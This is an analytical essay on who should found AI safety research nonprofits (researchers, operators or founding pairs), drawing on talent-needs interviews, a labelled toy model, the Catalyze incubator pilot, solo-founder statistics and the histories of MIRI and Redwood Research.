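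The estimates differ partly because they are about different jobs. The optimists were mostly thinking of operations and relations with outsiders. This small group disagreed about research managers, who oversee researchers' projects and whose work is closer to a founder's. One interviewee thought a strong project manager without a background close to research would struggle, while another thought that seniority mattered more and that the manager would learn the context in weeks.

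The optimists' comparison also favours operators because it sets a working knowledge of AI safety against a mastery of management. A researcher may get a working knowledge of management quickly too, while an operator may need years before they can tell which of two alignment research agendas deserves the next five years of funding. A founder with the final say needs something close to mastery of both fields, and nobody has measured how long either takes to master. The argument is much stronger for an operator who leaves the research agenda to someone else.

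Operators from business may have more to learn than the optimists suggest. The interviewee with the most hiring experience said the best sign of a good operations hire was previous work at a nonprofit, where people get used to compliance duties and funding cycles. Another interviewee, who was used to guiding decisions by revenue and product performance, found no comparable measures at an AI safety organization and had to help create them. A former company executive who founds a safety nonprofit would have to learn the field and this kind of management at the same time.

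### Freeing researchers to work

A good operator can also make other people more productive. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, an organization that can't fill a post like head of operations may be unable to grow, and a good hire might let it take on several more researchers. Suppose ten researchers each lose half a day a week to contracts, expenses and recruitment. An operator who takes over this work frees the equivalent of one full-time researcher, which is worth about as much as the operator's salary. The gain is much bigger if the organization was turning away good applicants because nobody had time to recruit and manage them.

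Older evidence suggests that the need appears as organizations grow. *Talent Needs in Technical AI Safety* (yams, Jones and colleagues, 2024) summarized 31 interviews that MATS held in the winter and spring of 2024 with senior researchers, leaders, funders and others. It distinguished "Iterators", strong experimenters who work in quick cycles, from "Amplifiers", who mainly make other researchers more productive. Technical organizations with 10 to 30 full-time staff wanted Amplifiers more than Iterators, while safety teams at the big AI companies wanted Iterators more.

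The interviews were anonymous, and yams and colleagues reported their impression of a consensus rather than counting answers. The results are also more than two years old. By late 2025 Kidd thought that growing organizations increasingly wanted Amplifiers and that AI would increasingly replace or supplement Iterators, which would strengthen the case for people who can manage. However, an Amplifier in this scheme is a kind of researcher, so the teams were asking for colleagues who understood the work and could also run it. An executive from outside the field might not have qualified. Organizations with 10 to 30 staff also already have founders, so what they look for in a hire may differ from what a new organization needs in a founder.

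Most of this supports hiring operators, whoever the founder is. The operations specialist who warned new organizations about hiring in the wrong order assumed the founder would be a researcher, and concluded that the founder's most valuable hire is often someone to take over operations so that the founder can go back to research.

### Evidence of a shortage

People who want to raise operators' standing often argue that the field is short of experienced operators. If there were plenty, researcher founders could simply hire them. Much of the recent evidence comes from the organizers of a new three-month residency for generalists. They counted about 20 research fellowships, with 2,000 to 2,500 trainees expected in 2026, and about seven programmes for other work, such as journalism, policy and entrepreneurship, with about 300 expected. They estimated that existing routes into field-building lead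 to only five to ten generalist hires a year.

Comparing more than 2,000 fellows with ten hires exaggerates the imbalance, because fellowships are training places rather than jobs. Training places for researchers outnumber those for others by about seven or eight to one. The organizers estimate that a few thousand researchers and a few hundred others work in AI safety today, so the mix of training places may roughly match the mix of existing jobs. Their figure for research fellows is partly extrapolated from data that ends in late 2024. It also includes SPAR, a remote programme that takes part-time participants and, according to Kidd, accepted about 300 people in one round.

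The organizers' account of recruitment is more persuasive. They say an advertisement for a research job often brings in dozens of qualified applicants, while one for a non-research job may attract hundreds, of whom at most five meet the core requirements. They base this on two years of running training programmes, their own hiring, and conversations with about 30 senior leaders. They don't name the organizations, so others can't check the numbers. They were also recruiting for their own programme at the time.

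The size of the shortage also depends on what employers require. The organizers counted only applicants who were generally competent, strongly committed to the mission and well informed about AI safety. They accept that outsiders can handle finance, law and human resources, and apply this standard to jobs like programme management. An employer who agreed with the optimists that people learn quickly would find more of the applicants acceptable.

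The organizers include founders, of research and other organizations, among the hardest people to find. But Zurek found no solid evidence that AI safety has too few founders of any kind. Zurek knew of no incubator that had published anything about a lack of promising founders, and thought there might already be enough of them but too little support. Kidd has said that Catalyze Impact, an incubator for AI safety organizations, received a great many applications from researchers, and that about a tenth of MATS alumni have founded something. Neither fact shows how many operators would like to found an organization.

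These accounts are not independent, so their agreement counts for less. A small group of people may be repeating one another's impressions. Zurek, who had been in the field for only four months, warns in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* that much of the material comes from a few prolific sources, especially Kidd and MATS. Kidd also gave feedback on Zurek's draft, as did people behind the residency and the 2026 interviews.

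### Operators who cannot find work

Hobbhahn's experience at Apollo suggests the opposite. By 2023, he had stopped worrying about hiring operations staff because Apollo had many good applicants. But he was describing one organization at a time when the field was smaller. Apollo also had an experienced chief operating officer from early on, so those applicants may have been suited to more junior jobs. Much of the later concern is about senior people who can build and run an operations department.

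Some of those senior people seem to be out of work. In one online discussion about the need for "founder-level" operators, a participant knew several people interested in AI safety who probably fitted the description, including former founders and people with years of experience in management or consulting. A few wanted to stay in Europe or had families, but on the whole they weren't especially constrained. The description was hard to test anyone against, since it covered people who were resourceful and decisive, had strong intuitions about managing others, and could move between small details and strategy. One of the two interviewers, who had built and run operations at several small businesses, searched four job boards for about five weeks in 2025 and found 25 generalist openings in AI safety that suited his skills.

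Both sides could be right if employers have trouble recognizing good operators. Employers in the 2026 interviews disagreed about what to look for. Some put commitment to the mission first, and others thought that anyone willing to accept the field's pay had already shown enough commitment. The interviewers suspected that some employers mistake a newcomer's ignorance of the field's vocabulary for a lack of commitment. Most employers hired through personal connections, which doesn't help capable candidates they have no connection to. The leader of a small, established research organization said that finding operations staff was not a major problem because a referral had solved the most recent difficulty.

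A commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* knew quite a few very competent builders who had left AI safety and effective altruism, partly because researchers had so much more status. The commenter also wondered whether organizations that insist on hiring insiders are not good enough at managing anyone else. If so, better management would reduce the shortage of generalists more than additional training programmes would.

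Experienced operators who can't get a job in AI safety have one advantage over leading scientists as founders, because starting an organization wouldn't take them away from other work in the field. But if employers rejected them for not understanding AI safety well enough to run a programme, that weakness would do more damage if they were choosing an organization's whole research agenda.

### Staff or founders

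A shortage of operations staff is a poor argument for having operators found organizations. If good senior operators are scarce, one who founds an organization may leave another without its head of operations. If they are plentiful, a researcher who founds an organization can hire one and keep the final say.

The case for operators as founders is stronger if good operators won't join as staff. Someone who has built a company may not want to spend years under a brilliant but disorganized researcher, in a field that gives operations work little credit. Offering that person a founder's title and real power could be the only way to recruit them. Kidd's complaint about status supports this argument, because the more a field looks down on support roles, the more it has to offer people who could have led elsewhere. But this is a reason to give operators power over hiring and money, and it doesn't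 explain why they should also control the research.

Operators may be most useful as founders where the research method already exists and the field needs more people applying it. One critic of Kidd's post objected that founders who collect ideas by circulating pitches and talking to investors will end up starting a fifth company to test AI models, when the real gaps are ones nobody is talking about. Kidd didn't mind that prospect, because he counted only three or four testing organizations of a decent size and thought they had very few people to examine large models that keep changing. He saw room for others to specialize in areas like biological or cyber risk, and would have welcomed a doubling of organizations like METR and Apollo. An operator who can hire and manage 30 people might do more for that expansion than a researcher who has an original idea but doesn't want to manage, although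 Nanda would warn that even a borrowed agenda requires constant judgement.

An organization founded by an operator would give work to some of the thousands of people leaving research fellowships. But most of them are junior and need supervision, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says that experienced researchers who can supervise them are scarce. An operator founder would have to recruit one of those researchers before anyone else could start useful work, competing with other safety organizations and the big AI companies. A researcher who could choose among them would probably ask how much say they would have over the research.

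## The case for pairing a researcher with an operator

If the operator agrees to share decision-making from the start, the researcher and operator become a founding pair. Kidd and Nanda, who disagree about how much experience a founder needs, can both accept this arrangement. Kidd thinks pairing strong technical and operations people is a good way to start many organizations, though he adds that in a small start-up everyone usually contributes to everything.

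The argument for pairs is that a research organization needs both research judgement and execution, and few people are good at both. The argument against is that two leaders have to keep agreeing, which takes time and sometimes fails. An invented example can show how large these drawbacks would have to be before a founder did better alone.

### An invented example

Suppose an organization's output is the quality of its direction multiplied by the share of its effort not lost to poor execution. Direction quality ranges from 0, for worthless questions, to 1, for the best available ones. An organization loses effort when, for example, a grant application fails because it lacked a proper budget, or a good researcher leaves because nobody managed them. Nobody has measured any of these quantities.

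| Founder | Direction | Effort kept | Multiplied | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher alone | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 1.60 |
| Operator alone | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 1.40 |
| Pair | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 1.80 |

The pair is slightly worse than the researcher at direction and slightly worse than the operator at execution, because each founder sometimes defers to the other. Before subtracting time lost to coordination, the pair still produces about a third more than the lone researcher. Coordination would have to take up about 26 percent of the pair's output, or more than one day of the whole team's week, to erase that lead. An operator who hires someone to set the direction overtakes the lone researcher only if the hire raises direction quality from 0.5 to 0.67.

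The pair's lead shrinks quickly if the founders compromise more than this. If direction and execution are both 0.8, output is 0.64, and losing about 6 percent of that to coordination eliminates the lead.

The value of an operator also depends on team size, because the operator takes a place that could have gone to another researcher. If the operator does no research, the pair's team of three has two people doing research and produces about 1.6, while the lone researcher's team has three and produces 1.8. The teams are almost level at four people, and at ten the pair's team produces about 7.3 and the researcher's 6.0. A researcher with two collaborators may therefore do better without an operator until the team grows.

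If the two abilities add instead of multiplying, the pair still comes first, but its lead over the researcher falls from about 35 percent to 12.5 percent, and losing 11 percent to coordination would cancel it. The direction quality at which the operator overtakes the researcher hardly changes, at 0.70. When abilities add, a founder's strength can make up for a weakness, so there is less reason to bring in someone else to fix it.

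For research findings, multiplying the two abilities seems more accurate than adding them. Even a perfectly run team learns nothing useful from studying a pointless question, and a brilliant agenda produces nothing if the founder never gets a grant. But some of an organization's output doesn't depend on its direction, since a badly chosen project can still teach people how to run experiments. To that extent the abilities add, and the case for a pair is weaker than the multiplied figures suggest.

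### How many people can do both

A founder with a direction quality of 1.0 who also kept 90 percent of the team's effort would outperform the pair and avoid disagreements with a cofounder, but such people are hard to find. Suppose that 1,000 people want to found research organizations, that 100 of them meet a funder's standard for research judgement, and that 100 meet its standard for execution. If the abilities are unrelated, about 10 people meet both standards. Another 90 meet only the research standard and 90 meet only the execution standard, so pairing them would give the funder up to 90 more teams to choose from.

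More people clear both bars if the two abilities go together, perhaps because both depend on general intelligence or drive. At a correlation of 0.3 between clearing one bar and clearing the other, about 37 people clear both, leaving 63 possible pairs. At a perfect correlation, the same 100 people clear both bars and could found alone. If people with one ability tend to lack the other, as Kidd suspects, fewer than 10 clear both, and a funder has to rely almost entirely on pairs.

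Kidd's suspicion may partly reflect the people he meets, because someone who runs a selective programme seldom meets people who are good at neither research nor execution. Even if the two abilities are unrelated among all 1,000 people, they will look opposed among the 190 who are good at one or both. In that group, only a tenth of the good researchers are good at execution, while everyone who isn't a good researcher is good at execution.

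Habryka also thinks that people with both abilities are scarce. In mid-2026 he told Austin Chen of the funding platform Manifund that almost everyone around him was improvising their management. He believes that people in Silicon Valley have learned a lot over decades about how to run organizations, and he couldn't think of another chief executive near him who had properly absorbed that knowledge. He named the heads of Redwood Research and METR among those who hadn't. But Kidd counts both of them as successful founders, so if Habryka is right about their management, a safety research organization can apparently do well without that knowledge.

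Ninety possible pairs would also produce far fewer than 90 organizations, because the two people have to meet, want to work on the same problem, and trust each other. If only one in five researchers found a suitable partner, there would be 18 pairs. That is still more than the 10 people who could found an organization alone, but the advantage depends on how many researchers find a suitable partner.

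### What a second founder costs

Catalyze Impact, the incubator that received so many applications from researchers, set out to do this matching. In a 2023 plan, it listed poor co-founder fit first among the reasons its new organizations might fail to have much impact, and rated the chance of such failures as medium to high. To reduce the risk, it intended to select people who were easy to work with and bring together participants with complementary skills.

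Conflict between founders is especially hard to settle because neither can dismiss the other. Habryka said he had seen a conflict between two employees threaten to tear an organization apart, and that good advice on such situations was hard to find. A boss can settle a dispute between employees, but two founders who each control half of the organization may need a board to decide. In a new nonprofit, the board is often a few friends and advisers whom the founders chose.

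Choosing a co-founder in a hurry makes a bad match more likely. Catalyze planned for up to 20 participants, including at least eight researchers and eight entrepreneurs, so each researcher would have about eight operators to choose from. If one pairing in ten would work, given temperament, research interests and where each person is willing to live, a researcher would have a 57 percent chance of meeting at least one suitable partner. The chance of pairing with one would be lower, because two researchers might want the same person. Catalyze expected that cutting the group to 16 would leave fewer people with a co-founder and could badly reduce the number of successful organizations.

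The participants also had little time to choose a partner. According to Catalyze Impact's call for applicants, they would test how well they worked together on joint projects, mostly online, in November and December, and decide towards the end of that phase whether to go on to London with the partner they had found. Two months is a third of the trial period Hobbhahn recommended. Projects of that length may show whether someone is reliable and pleasant, but the founders probably won't have faced a failed experiment or a shortage of money yet.

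Founders can also leave it unclear who has the final say. Suppose an AI company offers a new organization a testing contract that would pay six months of salaries. The operator wants to accept for the money, but the researcher wants to refuse because the tests would take the team away from a more important question. A rule that the researcher decides research and the operator decides money doesn't help here, because the decision involves both. The same is true of many of the biggest decisions in a small organization.

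### Three ways to share the lead

A researcher and an operator can found an organization as equals, or the researcher can be in charge with the operator as second. The researcher can also found it alone and hire an operator later. These designs differ in how much the operator can change about the organization and in how easily it can recover from a bad match.

Making the founders equal gives the best chance of attracting an operator who could lead elsewhere, because the operator gets real power, but it also carries the greatest risk of deadlock. Dividing decisions between the founders helps with routine matters, but they still need a way to settle a dispute like the one over the testing contract. They could give one founder the final decision on anything that affects the research, or agree in advance that a named board member will break ties. FAR.AI's founders are a researcher and an operator,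 but you can't tell from a shared title which of these arrangements a pair uses.

Company founders seem to be sharing ownership more equally. Carta, which manages start-ups' ownership records, reports in *Dynamic duos* (2026) that two-founder teams are dividing their shares more equally than ever. Equal splits among three-founder teams rose from 21 percent to 27.3 percent in a year, according to its *Founder Ownership Report 2026* (2026). These figures are little evidence of whether equal teams do better, and equal shares don't always mean equal power, since one founder can own half of a company and still defer to the other. Nonprofit founders have no shares to divide, so they have to write down who makes decisions.

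When the researcher is in charge, the operator runs hiring, money and administration but can be overruled on all three, so the organization counts as founded by a researcher, not by a pair. In the invented example, the researcher might keep direction at 1.0 while the operator raises execution to 0.8, giving an output of 0.80, almost the same as the equal pair's, with less risk of deadlock. This design suits people who think direction matters most and good judgement about it is hard to hire. Its weakness is that a researcher who is bad at management can overrule an operator who is good at it, for instance by keeping a brilliant colleague whom nobody else wants to work with, and the operator leaves if this happens often.

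Hiring an operator later avoids a rushed match. The researcher can choose from more people once there is a salary to offer, can see what work the organization needs done, and can dismiss someone who turns out badly. But much of the hardest operational work comes before the first grant, when there is no money to pay anyone. Suppose the researcher works alone for nine months at an output of 0.60, then hires an operator who raises it to 0.80. The average over eighteen months is 0.70. An equal pair that starts on the first day does better only if it loses less than about 13 percent of its output to coordination. The limit would be twice that if the researcher never hired anyone. Some of the argument for pairs is therefore an argument for hiring an operator early.

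A famous research team like Resolution's can wait to recruit an operator, because funders will probably forgive an incomplete budget. An unknown researcher who needs an operator's help to win the first grant has to recruit one before applying, and may have to offer a founder's title in place of a salary.

### What happened in the Catalyze pilot

The Catalyze pilot is the closest thing AI safety has to a trial of deliberately matching co-founders. Catalyze Impact's *AI safety incubation program applications open* lists finding a co-founder first among the programme's main components. Applicants could be technical people, operational or entrepreneurial generalists, or all-rounders with some of both. The generalists needed only an introductory course's worth of AI safety knowledge, so Catalyze was relying on their partners for research judgement.

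The pilot, run in the winter of 2024/25, drew over 200 applicants and incubated 11 organizations, according to a later job advertisement from Catalyze Impact (2025). Participants said that the programme had either made their organization possible or sped it up by 11 months on average. That is a large gain from a programme of about three months, but it is based on participants' own estimates of what they would have done otherwise. Founders who have just received introductions to mentors and funders are likely to be generous in those estimates. It is also unclear how the average accounts for organizations that wouldn't have existed without the programme.

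Catalyze Impact's introduction to the 11 organizations names a single founder for seven: TamperSec, More Light, Lyra Research, Luthien, Live Theory, Anchor Research and an unnamed organization then still in stealth. Wiser Human, Aintelope and the AI Leadership Collective have two founders each, and Netholabs has three. The programme was built around finding co-founders, but it produced mostly single-founder organizations, at least as listed there.

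This doesn't necessarily mean that matching failed. Some participants already had a project. TamperSec's founder, for example, had been working on it full-time since September 2024. Others may have preferred founding alone to founding with the wrong person, and a good test of fit should allow that choice. A single founder can also have colleagues. Live Theory, for example, sought funding for about four researchers and developers who were already giving it much of their time.

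Two of the single founders, Ronak Mehta of Lyra Research and Jacques Thibodeau, who was running the stealth organization, were both working on ways to automate safety research and later founded Coordinal Research together. Mehta gave co-founder matching some of the credit. If Coordinal replaced both of their earlier projects, five of the remaining ten organizations have a single founder, and 11 of the 16 named founders have a partner. Catalyze had hoped that at least three in five participants would find a co-founder through the programme and still be working with them four months after it ended. We can't tell from the list whether Catalyze met that target, because some partners may have arrived together and some participants may have founded nothing.

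Coordinal is also a pair of researchers. Four teams started with more than one founder. Wiser Human's two founders come from digital risk management, one with a background in AI and the other in software and product management. The AI Leadership Collective runs fellowships and isn't a research organization. The descriptions of Aintelope and Netholabs don't identify anyone as the operator. The pilot therefore provides hardly any evidence about how well a researcher and an operator work together, even though pairing them was the original idea.

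Early funding doesn't show an advantage for pairs either. Luthien, which had one founder, raised almost $190,000 through Catalyze's network within two months of starting. Coordinal raised $110,000 and Wiser Human $15,000. Catalyze chose to highlight these three organizations, and they had different needs, so the comparison can't show that single founders do better. Luthien's founder, Jai Dhyani, said he had no idea how to build a company or nonprofit when he arrived and felt confident about starting one by the end. He may have learned enough about running an organization in three months to do without an operator, at least for the first stage.

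Catalyze planned to run several programmes a year from 2026. Nobody seems to have published results from a later group, or a count of how many of the original 11 organizations are still operating and with which founders. The sums above date from the first months after the pilot, when it was too early to tell whether a pair would last. Manifold's *Founder In Residence* (2026), a page of working notes from about May, claims that AI safety has not had a single successful incubator and that the field has plenty of ideas but is bad at execution. It gives no evidence for either claim and argues for a different model, in which founders develop ideas that the host organization already has.

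Habryka has advised perhaps two dozen people not to start an incubator, usually because they had never done valuable work of the kind they wanted to incubate. Kidd had a milder version of this worry when he gave Catalyze an early grant, because two of its three core members had little experience founding or growing organizations, and none seemed to have much experience choosing safety projects to fund. But he saw nobody else preparing to start an incubator, and he knew from MATS that most trainees lacked both entrepreneurial experience and suitable co-founders among their contacts. Matching researchers with operators takes some ability to judge both, so an incubator has the same problem as a founder hiring for a skill they lack.

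### Whether AI tools can replace a co-founder

AI tools can now do much of an operator's work, which includes drafting contracts, preparing budgets and tracking applications. If they halved everyone's losses from poor execution in the invented example, the lone researcher would reach 0.80 and the pair 0.88. The pair would still be ahead, but losing about 9 percent to coordination would erase its lead, whereas before it would have taken 26 percent. A researcher who expects the tools to keep improving has less reason to share power with an operator.

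More people are founding companies alone. The share of new American start-ups with a single founder rose from 23.7 percent in 2019 to 36.3 percent in the first half of 2025, according to Carta's *Solo Founders Report 2025* (2025). Data from Stripe Atlas, a service for registering companies, put the share at 63 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Exame's *Startups de uma pessoa só* (2026) warns against comparing the two figures, because Stripe counts companies when they register and Carta counts those that already have a capital structure. Many people who register a company alone may find a partner or give up before their company appears in Carta's data.

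It is harder to say how much of this growth is due to AI. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) compares new firms in areas with high and low levels of AI before and after ChatGPT's release. In the high-AI areas, executive teams shrank by about 0.016 people from an average of 2.03, or roughly one fewer executive for every 62 new firms. The effect came mainly from small firms. The decline is in the expected direction but far too small to suggest that AI had replaced the second founder in most of these firms.

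Kim, Kang and Song (2026), in *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top*, found a much bigger change in who starts projects when they studied about 160,000 launches on Product Hunt, a website where people present new digital products. Launches rose by 40 percent in the year after ChatGPT appeared. By 2025, launches by individuals had grown nearly 90 percent more than launches by teams, and the individuals' share rose most in categories where teams had been common. But much of the growth came from products that their makers didn't update within a year, and teams' share of the products that ranked highest on launch day rose.

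These results suggest that AI makes it easier to start alone but not to reach the top alone. But Kim and colleagues measured success by a ranking based largely on users' votes, and two people can ask more friends to vote than one can. Better founders may also find it easier to attract partners, in which case teams would do well even if the second person added little. The study counts any two or more makers as a team, so it doesn't distinguish a pair of programmers from a programmer and a salesperson. The data end in July 2025, and the tools have improved a lot since then.

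Investors still prefer teams. Single founders started 35 percent of the companies Carta counted in 2024, but only 17 percent of those that raised venture capital by the end of that year (Funds Society, 2025). Carta speculated that investors want someone to take over if a founder leaves, and perhaps a commercial founder to complement a technical one. A grantmaker might well want the same from a safety organization. But if funders prefer pairs, pairs will get more money and look more successful. Researchers may likewise look more successful because funders like their credentials.

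Many solo founders later bring in other people. Exame reports that single founders on Carta make their first hire after a median of 399 days, sooner than teams do, which suggests that some of them are hiring people to do work a co-founder would have done. Inc. Russia, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes an entrepreneur who ran her company alone for nine months before hiring an engineer. The same article reports that AI-focused companies in a study of 50,000 start-ups had about 25 percent fewer staff than the others. A smaller staff reduces the need for an operator, but someone still has to do the remaining management work.

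Coordinal's founders chose to work together, even though they were among the people most likely to think that AI could replace colleagues. In one funding request, Thibodeau had predicted that more than 99 percent of his organization's employees would be AIs, but he also asked for money for three technical co-founders. Mehta had wanted to spend most of a $100,000 budget on running AI models. Habryka doubts that good tools will let someone with nothing but ideas succeed alone, because founders still have to talk to users, keep revising what they make, and do a lot of tedious work.

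Some of an operator's work at a research organization also depends on other people's trust. AI tools can draft a request for access to a company's unreleased model, but the company will want to know who is responsible if something leaks. A founder has to tell a colleague that their project is ending, even if AI can suggest how to say it. If AI takes over the paperwork first, operators will spend more time on relationships and staff, and the researchers who can manage without an operator will be those who are already good with people.

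### Where the positions divide

People who favour researchers, operators or pairs can agree on nearly all of this and still choose differently, because they disagree about three things.

One question is whether research judgement can be hired. In the invented example, the result depends on whether the operator's hired direction reaches 0.67. People who think a good operator can find and keep an excellent research director will put it well above that and see no need for a researcher among the founders, while those who think only researchers can recognize good judgement will put it close to 0.5. The answer probably varies with the work. An operator expanding a proven kind of model testing can ask several experts whether a candidate is good and get fairly consistent answers, but the experts will disagree if the operator wants to start a new line of alignment theory.

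They also disagree about whether poor direction or poor execution does more damage. When the two multiply, a 10 percent loss of either lowers the score equally, so the answer depends on how widely founders differ on each. If the best research agenda is worth ten times as much as an ordinary one, an operator with an ordinary agenda scores 0.09 even with good execution. If a funder has already picked a good problem, the operator's direction might be 0.8 and the total score 0.72, which beats the researcher. Direction can also be negative, meaning that the project does harm. Habryka told Chen that anyone trying to influence AI who doesn't see a substantial chance of making things worse is probably very wrong. Good execution makes a harmful project more harmful. Execution can't fall below zero in the same way, but poor execution can end a good project before it produces anything.

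The remaining disagreement is about whether a second founder adds enough to justify the extra coordination. The answer depends on how the two people met, how well they know each other, and whether they have agreed on who makes decisions. It also depends on the alternative, because a pair that would do much better than a lone researcher may do no better than a researcher who hires a good operator in the first year. The closest evidence comes from companies founded on university research, including a group of Italian spin-offs. A funder could learn more by asking each new organization who has the final say over the agenda, hiring and money, then asking again two years later, even if a founder has left.

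## What the histories of safety research nonprofits show

The histories of six organizations that began as safety nonprofits offer some evidence on whether poor direction or poor execution does more damage. MIRI and Redwood Research, which have described their mistakes most openly, lost more to research that didn't work out than to bad administration, though Redwood also hired too fast and managed people badly. Apollo Research, whose founder was still a doctoral student, had more trouble raising money than choosing what to study. The evidence on METR, FAR.AI and LawZero is thinner.

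### MIRI

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, when hardly anyone worked on AI safety. He was about 20 and had not had much of a career in either research or management. He became one of the institute's researchers, and a series of other people ran it.

Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* credits one of them, Luke Muehlhauser, with turning MIRI around as executive director from 2011 to 2015. He improved its execution by making it more professional and raising its reputation with donors. MIRI also changed direction under him, selling its annual conference, cutting back on public outreach and concentrating on mathematical research. Because execution and direction changed at about the same time, it is hard to say which change helped more. Muehlhauser later became the funder who asked for help finding founders.

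His successor, Nate Soares, was a researcher, but a newer one than most research institutes would choose as director. Soares was working at Google when he attended his first MIRI workshop in December 2013. According to *Upcoming AMA with new MIRI executive director Nate Soares*, he took over after a little more than a year as a research fellow, during which he wrote a dozen papers, half of them as main author.

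Soares soon had an operator as his deputy. In March 2016, MIRI announced that Malo Bourgon would be chief operating officer and second-in-command (MIRI, 2016). Bourgon had joined in 2012 after a master's degree in engineering. He took charge of the operations staff, events, finances and internal systems, and MIRI also expected him to help Soares with strategy and outreach.

MIRI then had plenty of money. Timelines Wiki reports that cryptocurrency donors and Open Philanthropy greatly increased its funding in 2017. In 2018 MIRI began keeping much of its research private by default to prevent misuse, which also made it harder for outsiders to notice if the research was failing. Soares and Yudkowsky eventually lost hope in the lines of research they had believed in most and found no others they thought promising. Bourgon thought it had been hard on MIRI that both its chief executive and its founder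 expressed so much despair.

So an organization with money and a capable deputy could still run out of research its leaders believed in, and better administration would not have changed that. The loss of hope then became a management problem too, because morale was low, as Soares acknowledged.

In June 2023, after a trial that began in February, Bourgon, the operator, became chief executive and Soares became president. Soares called the change largely "an enshrinement of the status quo", since Bourgon had been running MIRI day to day for many years. He also thought that growing public concern about AI had created social and political opportunities that Bourgon was better suited to pursue. MIRI was changing its focus at the time, and it hired a communications manager who had led large engineering teams at Google.

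Bourgon's new title didn't give him the final say over everything. He did not join the board, where Soares had a seat and Yudkowsky became chair. MIRI said Yudkowsky's appointment reflected how much his views already influenced its strategy. Because the three men disagreed about which technical research was most promising, the board gave each of them his own budget for the research he favored, in addition to the research that MIRI funded as a whole. Most new organizations couldn't afford to give each leader a separate research budget.

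Bourgon received one of those budgets, which suggests that the board trusted his judgement about research. By then he had spent 11 years at MIRI. His career is good evidence that an operator can learn the field well enough to lead a research organization, but not that an operator can do so within a few months of arriving. He still runs MIRI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Malo Bourgon* also lists him on the executive committee of a project on AI and nuclear command systems, which is closer to policy work than to the mathematics Soares was hired to do.

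### Redwood Research grows quickly

Redwood Research also had leaders with research backgrounds. Nate Thomas, its first chief executive, had a doctorate in physics and had published some machine learning papers as a student. Buck Shlegeris, its chief technology officer, had spent three years as a software engineer and two as a researcher at MIRI. Neither had led large-scale machine learning research.

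Open Philanthropy gave Redwood $10 million in 2021, when Redwood had little to show except its founders' reputations, and another $10 million in 2022. About a third of Redwood's funding paid for Constellation, a shared office in Berkeley that it ran for other safety groups. Even so, Redwood had far more money than most new organizations. One commenter pointed out that a technology start-up usually raises about $2 million for its first year or two, and only then about $10 million.

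In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt give the most detailed account of what happened next. When Redwood started in mid-2021, its whole technical staff of about six worked on one project, and more people joined them over the next six months. Late that year the leaders decided the project had gone well. They split Redwood between two lines of research and brought about 40 people to Berkeley for its first training camp, which lasted three weeks. Greenblatt helped with the camp and then joined Redwood as a researcher.

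Shlegeris now thinks they were too quick to call the project a success, since it had little influence on later work. He wishes they had assumed they would be bad at their first paper and chosen one that took a month, so that they could learn from their mistakes without losing much time. Starting with replications, as Hobbhahn advised new groups to do, would have had much the same effect.

Recruitment made the problem worse. Redwood was competing with the AI company Anthropic for staff. Shlegeris wanted Redwood to become the obvious place for safety researchers to go, and he felt a lot of pressure to make it look strong and competent. Redwood's announcement of its first project's results made them sound better than they were, and it had to publish a more cautious account after people complained. A separate operator might have kept recruiting away from the research, but an operator whose main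 job was to win those recruits might have wanted an even more impressive announcement.

Shlegeris most regrets how Redwood chose its second line of research, interpretability. He favoured it partly because he was good at inventing mathematical concepts, which turned out not to be the most useful skill for the work. Advocates of researcher founders seldom mention the risk that even a founder with good judgement will prefer the question that suits their own talents. An operator has less of a stake in the choice of method, but may also be less able to tell when a researcher is making excuses for a favourite.

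More experienced advice might not have kept Redwood from choosing work that its leaders came to regret. Redwood already had access to the kind of judgement that critics of inexperienced founders recommend. Paul Christiano, who had run the language model alignment team at OpenAI, sat on its board and proposed one of its original projects. According to Shlegeris, Christiano also thought that moving into interpretability was reasonable. Christiano, Cotra and Soares all praised Redwood publicly when it launched.

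By December 2022, Shlegeris had serious doubts about whether interpretability deserved so much of Redwood's effort. Redwood was running a second training programme, this time entirely about interpretability, and had temporarily brought in 30 to 50 junior people for it. Greenblatt remembers that Redwood's leaders were already much more pessimistic about the subject before the programme began.

### The 2023 critique and the replies

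In March 2023 a group of anonymous critics published an assessment of Redwood on the Effective Altruism Forum. They thought it had too few senior machine learning researchers and had dismissed some of its more experienced ones. They blamed this for at least two disruptive changes of direction, each of which had led to several people losing their jobs. Redwood's research staff had ranged from 6 to 15 in two years, and about ten people had left.

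The critics thought Redwood had produced too little for the money. They considered its best paper no more impressive than one mainly by two independent researchers or another by two doctoral students, although they admitted to picking the best work on both sides. They guessed that 25 to 30 percent of Redwood's spending had gone into expanding projects before it had a research agenda it was confident in. They thought that with better advice, it could have done the same work over two years for $4 million to $8 million, instead of the roughly $14 million it had received for its own operations.

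Higher salaries accounted for some of the difference in cost. The critics calculated that Redwood had 3.5 times the annual funding of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, even though about as many people worked on catastrophic risks at each. A fairly junior engineer at Redwood earned $150,000 to $250,000 a year, while an academic researcher nearby earned $40,000 to $50,000. An independent organization without students has to pay salaries closer to those at companies, whoever founds it.

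The critics' complaints about management were more serious. They had heard of several people losing their jobs, sometimes with little warning, after a personal setback had temporarily made them less productive. They said that some job trials had lasted for months and that burnout was common. They thought Redwood's leaders cared too little about its working culture, which Redwood denied. The critics relied on confidential conversations, so outsiders can't check most of this. One commenter did describe learning from an automated email that a short contract had ended early, then getting no answer from several members of staff. After speaking to Shlegeris, the commenter attributed this to poor communication.

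Thomas replied that he shared many of the concerns but disagreed with parts of the assessment. He agreed that Redwood was producing too little research, and said this was largely because it hadn't had the right structure or good enough management.

Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who had advised Redwood, defended its choice of a difficult first project. He thought the critics' method would make any ambitious research programme look bad, because it is always easy to explain afterwards why a failed project was bound to fail. The critics replied that they objected to Redwood's approach, not its choice of problem. They thought Redwood might have found a better approach by reading more and talking more with specialists.

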